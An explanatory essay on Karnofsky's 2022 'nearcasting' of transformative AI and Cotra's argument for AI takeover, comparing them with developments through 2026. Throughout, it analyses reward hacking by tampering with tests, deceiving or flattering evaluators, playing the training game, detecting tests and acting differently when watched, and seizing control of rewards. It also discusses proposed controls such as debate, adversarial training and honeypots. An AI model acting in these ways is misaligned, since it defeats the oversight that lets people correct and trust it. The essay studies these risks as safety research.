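# Karnofsky's 2022 "nearcasting" of transformative AI: the scenario, its plans and how they compare with events

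## What nearcasting is and why Karnofsky turned to it

AI strategy nearcasting is a way of planning for very powerful AI by supposing that it arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Holden Karnofsky proposed it in *AI strategy nearcasting* (August 2022), the opening post of a series about an imagined company, Magma, that could build such an AI within about a year and must decide how to make it safe and what to do with it. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile. In January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*, he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

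In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future", and gave the industrial revolution as the most recent change on that scale. This definition is vague, as readers have complained. Much of his reasoning relies on a narrower idea, which he called PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. Human researchers are scarce and slow to train, but PASTA systems could copy themselves. The copies could work on making further copies cheaper and better, so progress might become explosive. Karnofsky put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about one half by 2060.

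### A grant-maker's difficulty

A funder who believes those odds will want to spend money in response, but Karnofsky found it hard to say on what, because an action that helps under one theory of the future often does harm under another. His main example, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), contrasts a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from haste, so it is useful to slow the race, build trust between governments and discourage heavy investment in AI. In the competition frame, the most important factor is who develops transformative AI first, so it may be useful to help the more trustworthy countries or companies move faster.

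A grant to start a new AI lab run by unusually careful people looks helpful in the competition frame, because it raises the odds that careful people make the decisive choices. It looks harmful in the caution frame, because it adds another lab to the race and brings dangerous systems closer.

Much of the disagreement depends on how hard it is to avoid misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Expert opinion gave a funder little guidance. Karnofsky cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that such problems would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. He gave serious weight to both frames, though he feared that people would overrate competition because it is more exciting and more lucrative. A few things, including technical research on alignment, looked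 worthwhile either way. Beyond those, he faced a question about machines of unknown design that might be decades off.

### The now-cast as a model

Nearcasting makes the question easier by holding most of the unknowns fixed. Karnofsky took the word from the "now-cast", the website FiveThirtyEight's estimate of who would win an election held today. That is easier than predicting the real result, because the forecaster can ignore whatever happens before the vote. Karnofsky similarly ignores how AI methods, governments and safety research might change over the coming years. He assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world relatively similar to today's (most simply, because it comes soon and from methods already in use) and asks what people should do then. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), he compared this to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will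 end up.

He claimed three benefits, all of which he called speculative. First, once planners have a worked-out answer for the near case, they can ask how the real future is likely to differ and which recommendations would change. Second, nearcasting draws attention to the most urgent scenarios. If transformative AI comes early, the world will probably still look familiar and few people will have prepared, so advance thinking is most useful in that case. Third, anyone who repeats the exercise every few years can see how the recommendations change and perhaps learn from that. Karnofsky would not call this a "good" feedback loop, only a welcome one in a field that has hardly any. Even that may be too favorable, because repeating the exercise tracks a forecaster's opinions, which can change a lot without becoming more accurate.

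Karnofsky's chief reservation about nearcasting was that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that most of humanity's impressive knowledge relies heavily on observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight. He went ahead because the stakes were so high that a little clarity would be worth a lot, and because he thought the evidence against long-range futurism was weaker than its critics suppose, partly because past futurists seldom attached probabilities to their predictions. He also held that some features of the future are much easier to foresee than others. For example, one can expect the climate to warm over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day next month. It is difficult to tell which parts of a scenario can be foreseen, and Karnofsky did not claim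 to have a tested way of doing so.

One reader of the post objected that the name "nearcasting" resembles "now-casting" and so gives the method credibility it hasn't earned. Now-casting deserves some trust, the reader argued, because election and weather forecasters have a record of success and decent feedback, while nearcasting has neither. The reader half-seriously proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA.

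The reader and Karnofsky barely disagree on the facts, since Karnofsky had already conceded the poor feedback. He disputed how much a track record matters, because he thought the records of whole styles of thinking tend to be inconclusive. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives him some support. Sempere doubts that skill at short-term prediction carries over to long-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for next month but may be a bad one for the next twenty years. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen has about a four-in-five chance of being right for ten years in a row, and would then look better than a colleague who correctly says 2%.

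But this defence shows only that a good short-term record would not have been evidence for nearcasting. It doesn't supply the missing evidence. The objection to the name seems right, but the method can be defended without the comparison. Nearcasting is closer to scenario planning, which Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis (2024) recommends for AI as a complement to forecasting. Scenario planning is a group of methods for evaluating strategies when nobody can predict reliably. By that standard, a nearcast has to help people choose between plans, which it can do without being a good prediction.

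### The argument that Karnofsky builds on

Karnofsky takes Magma's name and its reason for worry from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022). Cotra, who worked under Karnofsky at the time, argued that a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold: companies race to train the most powerful models they can, the most straightforward training method keeps working as models grow, and companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. She assumed the racing and the thin precautions to explore what would happen if nobody took special care, so that others could then discuss what care to take. She was not predicting either one.

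The training method is "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. Magma starts with a neural network, which Cotra calls Alex, and trains it to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then trains Alex to imitate how a person would use a computer. After that, Magma uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts a task and receives a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The tasks include mathematics puzzles, games, programming, factual questions and business advice. Human evaluators may decide to base some scores on automatic measures, such as the points in a game or a check for bugs.

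Magma also trains Alex for safety in the same way. Its researchers look for lies, lawbreaking and other bad behaviour, set up situations that might provoke it, penalise it, and test again on new cases. Cotra expects this to work on everything people can recognise and test for. By the end, Alex passes every safety test Magma can devise.

Cotra worries that evaluators will sometimes give rewards based on false beliefs about a piece of work. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding this. Modern evaluators presumably have false beliefs of their own, as well as vanities and political loyalties that a skilful flatterer could exploit.

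For a more everyday example, suppose Magma asks Alex to repair a faulty program and rewards Alex if the program passes its tests. Alex can find and fix the fault, or it can rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. An evaluator who sees that every test has passed, but doesn't open the test file, will reward both equally. If the fault is too hard to find, Alex can get the reward only by tampering with the tests. This is usually called reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended.

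Cotra's argument depends on the model having what she calls situational awareness, meaning it can work out that it is a machine-learning model in training, where its rewards come from and what its evaluators tend to miss. She thought GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had little of this. She expected an AI capable of automating science to have a great deal, because it would read widely, deal with its evaluators constantly and do machine-learning research itself. Such an AI may end up playing the training game, which means behaving well in training because that earns reward, not because it has the intended aims. This behavior differs from honesty only when the evaluators are wrong and the AI can tell.

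The obvious remedy is to punish tampering whenever it comes to light. Some arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows why that might leave the cause in place. Let a pass earn 1 and a failure 0, and let tampering earn 1 if it goes unnoticed and cost $k$ if evaluators detect it. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and evaluators detect tampering with probability $p$, then tampering has the higher expected reward whenever

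$$p < \frac{1-q}{1+k}.$$

If Alex can honestly repair a hard fault 30% of the time, and the penalty for tampering equals the reward for a repair, tampering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 35%. With a penalty nine times the reward, that threshold drops to 7%. Heavier penalties leave fewer cases where Alex gains by tampering, but the remaining cases are the ones evaluators are least likely to detect. Magma then records fewer incidents, as it would if Alex had become honest. This is roughly what Cotra means when she says that punishing the warning signs "would likely select for patience". She thinks honesty can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see a way to gain by deceit.

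In the laboratory, the harm from all this is limited to some bad code and some flattery. The catastrophe comes after Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research in the outside world. They work too fast for people to follow, and the evaluators fall back on crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to earn them. If training has left Alex wanting something other than reward, seizing control would probably help it get that too. Karnofsky accepted the broad conclusion. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), he called disaster likely by default if existing methods led directly to powerful enough AI and nobody took specific countermeasures.

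The step most open to doubt is the one from "deceit would score higher" to "training will produce a deceiver", because training does not search through every possible strategy and select the best. Some people had suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience might be especially simple for a network to learn, so training might produce it even if it scored slightly lower. She replied that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to bet on methods being strong enough to automate science yet weak in exactly the way that suits us. That is a good reason to take precautions, but a weaker reason to put the chance of takeover above one half, because it depends on a guess about what training favours, and in 2022 nobody had measured that in models capable of such deceit.

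Cotra described evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then train it in a way that should reward using that ability, such as by rewarding it for approaching red objects. They would correctly predict beforehand that the model would do something else specific, such as approach purple objects. Many such results in different domains would show that people understand where training departs from maximising reward.

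### What can fairly be checked

Cotra's argument and Karnofsky's series are both conditional. If their conditions have not been met, that leaves them untested but doesn't show they are wrong, so the date alone is a poor test of either. Karnofsky's odds for 2036 are a separate forecast, and the absence of transformative AI before then can't refute them.

The assumptions, such as how companies train their models or how long a leading company can wait, can be checked as events unfold. Karnofsky said in advance that one of them, that the world changes little until transformative AI is close, would probably prove wrong, because it implies a very abrupt transition and he expected the real one to be less sudden. An error he predicted counts little against his judgment, but it still weakens any advice that depends on an abrupt transition.

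Parts of the mechanism should also show up in models that are far from transformative. Researchers can check whether models tamper with tests, and whether punishment stops the tampering or only hides it. A drop in incidents wouldn't settle this because, as Cotra pointed out, optimists and pessimists both predict one. Finding that a model cheats less when it has reason to think someone is watching would be more informative.

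We can judge Karnofsky's advice by whether the measures proved practicable and whether they caught or prevented anything. Adoption alone is weak evidence that the advice was good, and it is weakest at Anthropic, where Karnofsky now helps design the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. He also has a financial interest, through his wife, in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to METR's biographical note on him. Companies with no such tie to him provide better evidence.

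## The scenario's assumptions compared with 2023–2026

In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build something like PASTA within about a year, and they have not already built it without noticing. They expect to build it using human feedback on diverse tasks. They can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months to make it safer without a competitor deploying a similar but less safe one first. The rest of the world looks much as it did in 2022. AI has many commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it has not automated science, set off explosive growth or given anyone the means to overpower everyone else.

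Karnofsky chose this combination because it is easy to picture. On his blog, Cold Takes, he wrote that transformative AI within ten years did not seem out of the question. That is a much weaker claim than saying a company would foresee it a year in advance.

### Training by human feedback

In 2022, training on human feedback was a small addition to training on text prediction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts, and reinforcement learning then favoured the kinds of answer that people ranked highly. These steps together took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. Cotra and Karnofsky supposed that companies would scale this stage up until it produced a model able to automate science.

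Companies did scale it up, but mostly with a different grader. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI credited this skill to large-scale reinforcement learning and gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The model writes several answers to one problem. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

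$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one answer in four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the right answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. So the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and a way to check the answers. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, this way without any human examples of reasoning, and R1-Zero's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek used human preferences only in the last stage of training R1, to make its answers helpful and harmless on questions that no program can mark.

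*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some idea of how much ability the second stage adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models' scores on the company's index of general capability with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In his figures, tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5. o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5 predicted text much better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Some of o1's advantage comes from spending more computation on each answer, but reinforcement learning taught it to use that computation well.

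Text prediction still matters a great deal. Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The models' pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on its own code, so the change could be smaller for other kinds of text. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new model, OpenAI credits large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

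This changes who or what grades models in HFDT. Cotra worried most about human evaluators, whom a model could fool or flatter. A model can't flatter a program that checks a proof, but it can exploit a gap in the tests, so reward hacking remains possible. Training is still trial and error on diverse tasks, so the assumption Karnofsky's argument needed has held up well, even though "human feedback" no longer describes the grading well. He allowed for new architectures as long as models still gained their abilities in this way.

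He did not foresee how uneven the results would be. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six leading models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best ones did well on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. This may be because companies train models hardest on tasks that a program can grade, although open-ended tasks might simply be harder.

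### Knowing a year ahead

A model can be far better than human experts at one part of research and unreliable at the next, which makes it difficult to say how near transformative AI is. Some laboratories have nevertheless given dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company aimed to build an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

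OpenAI thinks it met the first goal on time. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it the research intern he had wanted, and that Greg Brockman, its president, said artificial general intelligence had arrived. If OpenAI also meets the second goal on time, it is about fifteen months from automating its own research, which is not far from Magma's position.

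Outside forecasters have often given much later dates. In surveys, the median expert has tended to predict that AI won't outperform people in nearly every occupation for decades. This milestone is much broader than the laboratories' goals, since a company could automate AI research while its models were still worse than good lawyers or film editors. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

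The laboratories have private evidence, but it isn't clear that they could learn from it what Magma's leaders know. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but this leaves out whatever reinforcement learning will add. The trend in loss can also change. Extending OpenAI's old trend by nine months from February 2026 gives a fall in loss of about 0.017, while the new rate gives about 0.12. People inside OpenAI may have expected this change, though their competitors presumably did not.

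Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have a different problem, which is that a company's scores could climb steeply while it remained unsure how much of a researcher's job was left to automate. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave each model about the same context as a new employee and marked its work by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested their successors. Neither met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they held the top two places on its index of benchmark scores.

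It may even be unsure how much AI is already speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what the evidence showed overall. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the assessment.

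People may not agree that transformative AI has arrived even when it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, cites Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as calling Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" or "jagged" general intelligence. Karnofsky's aside that Magma had not unwittingly built transformative AI looks more important now than in 2022.

This assumption has only partly held. The leading companies rightly take seriously the possibility that research will be automated within a year or two. But a company facing Magma's decision has a much weaker case for an expensive delay if it puts the chance at 30%.

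### Time to delay

Karnofsky wrote that Magma might be able to wait if it is well ahead in funding, algorithms or talent, or if its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is.

After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about a year passed before Anthropic and Google had models that clearly matched it, which made a long technical lead easier to believe in. Leads have since become much shorter. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1.

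For a recent case, take Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave its score as 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. According to an Epoch analysis of September 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap was worth

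$$\frac{174-169}{14}\times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the usual pace. That is already less than Karnofsky's minimum of six. And within about a week, Epoch reported OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level.

The 4.3 months is how long the frontier would usually take to rise by five points, while the week is how long Anthropic was alone at the top. That lead was short because OpenAI had been working on its next model all along. GPT-6 Astra was also between one and two and a half months old by then, which at the usual pace accounts for roughly two of the five points.

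Even the five-point gap is uncertain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which Epoch had raised to 169 by late October, a change of more than half the gap. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. On a different benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but thought it was bad at software engineering. If transformative AI comes from automating AI research, the lead that matters could be the one in software engineering, which the overall leader might not have.

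The index also leaves out unreleased models. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed out that Kaplan's figures include an unreleased Anthropic model at 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. These scores are on Anthropic's own scale and can't be compared with Epoch's. The difference shows how far Anthropic's private models are ahead of its public ones, but not how far Anthropic is ahead of other companies. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Either company could be several months ahead in private without the public scores showing it.

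Most people who have guessed at the real lead think it is small. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. This is close to Magma's plan, but CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month for that research. The forum post *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises the same doubt about the lead, arguing that everyone else is racing to automate AI research too.

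Some estimates are higher but concern somewhat different questions. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind it. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. This measure is closest to the assumption as Karnofsky phrased it, because he was worried about a less careful developer and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, but the lag still only just reaches his lower limit. The open-weight model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in Epoch's offline tests, at about $1,000 each.

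A company also has to be willing to use whatever lead it has. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes leaving Anthropic partly because its leaders seemed to need such a strong case before they would risk falling behind. In this account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and came to see pushing forward as desirable. Zarkesh is one former employee with a grievance, but any company that thinks itself more careful than the others has an incentive to push forward, since delay seems worse the more it trusts itself to lead.

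This assumption has fared worst. In October 2026 three companies were within three points of one another, so none could have counted on being able to wait six months by itself. Karnofsky's other reason, that competitors might be about as cautious, has become the more useful one. In November, Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan was willing to share measurements but thought loss alone was a poor basis for a limit, because a company could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. A delay as long as Magma's now seems to require such an agreement or a law.

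### A world otherwise little changed

Karnofsky's last assumption was that, until transformative AI arrives, AI will not have fully automated science and technology, the world economy will be growing by less than 30% a year (a threshold about ten times its present rate), and nobody will have used AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world.

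Taken literally, all this was still true in December 2026. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.3% for that year. At that rate the economy doubles in a little over twenty years, and at 30% it would double in under three. No company has much of an advantage over the others, as their scores show. Countries are less equal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but this falls well short of American domination.

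Science has changed the most. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It also writes most of the leading laboratories' code, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding. These facts sound close to full automation, but a large share of the code can go with a modest gain in speed. Suppose that coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The other half of the work takes as long as before, so the team as a whole speeds up by only

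$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8 \text{ times.}$$

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general limit. Even instant coding could at most double this team's speed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related point that AI makes code easier to produce, so people write more of it than they would if they simply worked faster, and counting lines of code overstates the gain.

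These bounds, together with the assumption that transformative AI is a year away, imply a very sudden transition. If growth is still 3% and people still do essential parts of every research project, but AI can do all of that work a year later, most of the change has to happen within that year. Karnofsky therefore expected the assumption to prove wrong, although he still thought the transition would be much faster than most people imagine.

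Karnofsky kept the assumption because it reduces the problem to one large decision, whether to deploy a very powerful system. Events have been much closer to the alternative he described, in which a company decides for the twentieth time in a year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than what is already available. Between September and mid-November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released at least six models at or near the top of Epoch's index, and few of them scored more than a few points higher than the one before.

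The steps may be getting larger. OpenAI's pretraining loss is falling faster than before, and Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point" on whether AI is accelerating AI research. If the acceleration continues, the transition could still end abruptly after a gradual start. Karnofsky's doubts about his own assumption have held up so far. A gradual approach gives a company in Magma's place weaker systems to learn from, but the company may never see a release so different from the last that everyone agrees to stop.

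## How the imagined company would align its AI, and how those methods have fared

A delay helps Magma only if the company knows how to use it. Karnofsky proposed a plan in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). The plan draws heavily on his conversations with Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. It combines many partial measures, and Karnofsky described most of their weaknesses himself.

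Ideally, Magma's AI would pursue what people would want if they fully understood what it was doing. Karnofsky didn't see how to train for that, because people don't know what they would want if they understood far more than they do. He thought some narrower properties might be easier:

- Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly simple questions. Magma could then ask whether a plan would leave people safe, informed and free from manipulation.
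- Corrigibility means letting people alter the AI or shut it down.
- Legibility means helping people understand the AI's reasoning. Suppose Magma asks for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as any now on sale. An illegible AI might supply baffling code and instructions for factory workers, and offer only its past successes as a reason to follow them. A legible one would teach engineers enough to design the panel themselves.

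Training may produce only the appearance of these properties. Evaluators can't yet compare an AI's answer with what it knows, so they reward answers that seem honest to the best judge available. An AI that accepts being shut down may have had no way to resist. Karnofsky would still train for the appearance of these properties and use other measures to check whether the AI really has them.

A recent proof shows how useful an illegible result can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that he published it only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with no ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof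 a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). People can therefore know the theorem is true without trusting Claude or reading the 17 million lines. But no program can check a solar panel factory this way, so Magma would need the explanation there.

### Rewarding the right behaviour

Magma's most basic task is to avoid rewarding deceit by mistake. One method is to split a hard task into pieces that people can judge, such as reviewing a large program one function at a time. But some faults appear only when the pieces work together, and some skills don't divide well. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubted in a reply to Karnofsky, written with a co-author, that a million chess players rated 1500, an ordinary club standard, could be organised to beat one player rated 2800. Checking work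 is often easier than doing it, but a club player can't always tell why a grandmaster's move is good.

Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a third system decides between them. This works if lies are harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories that only the debating models could read. The human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. However, they could rely on verified quotations from the story, and a dispute about new science may not offer evidence that is so easy to check. Lifland and his co-author were more pessimistic about debate than Karnofsky, partly because the theory behind it assumes a judge who reasons perfectly.

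Karnofsky also suggested rewarding plans instead of outcomes. Magma would ask for a plan that makes sense to people and score it before anyone carried it out, so the AI would gain nothing by tampering with the result. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a version of this in *MONA*, where a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model learned to write easy tests when its reward depended on the program passing them, but not when another model scored the tests on their own merits. This is good evidence that the method removes one kind of cheating. But the judge can still be fooled, and the AI can't learn strategies whose value the judge fails to see. Companies have mostly moved towards grading results automatically, which gives up this protection to make models more capable.

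Reward hacking has persisted as models have improved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisited gridworlds, small artificial environments where researchers can easily spot cheating by comparing the score an AI receives with how well it does the intended task. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct the reward hacking, which the paper attributes to capable models optimising an imperfect measure, not to particular training choices. Gridworld results can't show how often models cheat in a company's own training.

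*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The directions in which training moved a network's parameters changed much more in runs where the model learned to cheat than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions associated with clean training delayed shortcuts in mathematical reasoning and preserved more of the model's performance. But this method needs an example of clean training to start from, which Magma would find hardest to get on tasks where nobody can recognise cheating.

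Karnofsky thought Magma could compensate for some errors by giving especially large penalties for faults that are hard to detect. Lifland and his co-author replied that this requires evaluators to know how often they miss such faults, and to make very few false accusations. In the earlier example, where Alex can honestly repair a hard fault 30% of the time, a penalty equal to the reward deters tampering if evaluators catch half of it, as they may believe they do. If they really catch 5%, they would have to raise the penalty to 13 times the reward. But if they wrongly flag a fraction $f$ of honest repairs, and the penalty is $k$ times the reward, an honest repair is worth

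$$1-f(1+k)$$

on average. With $k = 13$, this is negative once $f$ exceeds about 7%, and Alex would do better to attempt nothing.

### Preparing for situations that training lacks

Even an AI trained with perfect rewards may see chances to seize power in the outside world that it never saw in training. Adversarial training, in which researchers provoke misbehaviour and penalise it, is meant to reduce this risk. If researchers do this often enough, the AI may come to avoid such behaviour reliably, or at least may never be confident that an apparent opportunity is real.

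In a footnote, Karnofsky imagined five rounds of this. Magma first finds and trains out bad behaviour in what it estimates to be the worst 1% of training cases. It then does the same for the worst 1% of those, and repeats this three more times. By the end it has dealt with cases so extreme that they make up only

$$0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$$

of ordinary training, or one in ten billion.

The chance of disaster in deployment could still be far higher, because this fraction covers only the kinds of situation found in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one case in a million after deployment is of a new kind, and that the AI misbehaves in a tenth of these. The new cases alone give a failure rate of $10^{-6}\times 0.1 = 10^{-7}$, a thousand times higher. At a billion cases a day, that is 100 failures a day instead of one every ten days.

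Some inputs are impossible to write down, such as Karnofsky's example of a sentence that begins with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022. He hoped researchers might find a way to describe such an input to a model without producing it, an idea Christiano had called relaxed adversarial training. If this worked, Magma could simulate a situation in which the AI could copy itself across the internet and overpower people, and train the AI not to.

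Now that the proof exists, Karnofsky needs a new example, but his point is stronger because an input that no trainer could have supplied came into existence in just over four years, with a model's help. Researchers still can't safely produce a real opportunity for an AI to take over.

Adversarial training also becomes less reliable if the AI can tell when people are testing it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats models' ability to reason about their own evaluation as one reason why cheating is no longer just a set of isolated bugs. Needham and colleagues measured models' ability to recognize tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported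 in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document released with the model in September 2025, that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. This figure probably understates how often the model recognized a test, since it could suspect one without saying so. Both models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

Karnofsky wanted Magma to limit the damage an AI could do if training failed. Magma should find and patch security holes, perhaps keep models in training off the internet, and watch for staff whom an AI could blackmail or manipulate. It should also ask a very capable AI for a readable guide to making a technology instead of letting the AI run the whole project. Companies have mostly not followed this last piece of advice. They now sell agents that write and run code for hours without anyone approving each step, because this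 autonomy is much of what makes the agents useful.

### Looking for hidden faults

Magma would test its AI to find out whether its methods had worked, rather than to train it further. Karnofsky suggested taking some work that had already passed inspection, such as a program rated safe, and examining it with 100 times the usual effort. Magma could also go back to early training episodes with better tools than it had at the time. If an audit found deceit, Magma should conclude that its methods were failing, improve them and warn others, rather than simply penalise the deceit and carry on.

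His most unusual proposal is to offer a misaligned AI something it wants. Magma would build a virtual world, ask the AI to help weaker systems there, and leave the AI a way to seize control of it. The company would promise to spend $10 million running the world and then shut down both the world and the AI, whatever the AI did. Since a takeover would not be punished, a misaligned AI would have a reason to reveal itself. The AI would have to be too weak to escape into the real world.

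A patient AI might still behave well, hoping that Magma would trust its successors and that those successors would one day reward it. Karnofsky thought this gamble unattractive compared with $10 million now. Lifland expected Karnofsky's argument to fail for very advanced systems. Another difficulty is that the AI has to believe Magma's promise, even though Magma will have presented it with false opportunities during much of its training.

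Magma could avoid some of this guesswork by reading the AI's internal state, the pattern of activity inside the network while it works. Karnofsky thought this might be most useful if Magma reserved it for tests. Rewarding internal states that look honest may train the AI to produce them whether or not it is honest. If the AI has never been penalized for its internal state, a reading is more likely to be accurate. Lifland and his co-author suggested a compromise in which Magma trains with one reading tool and keeps a very different one for checking.

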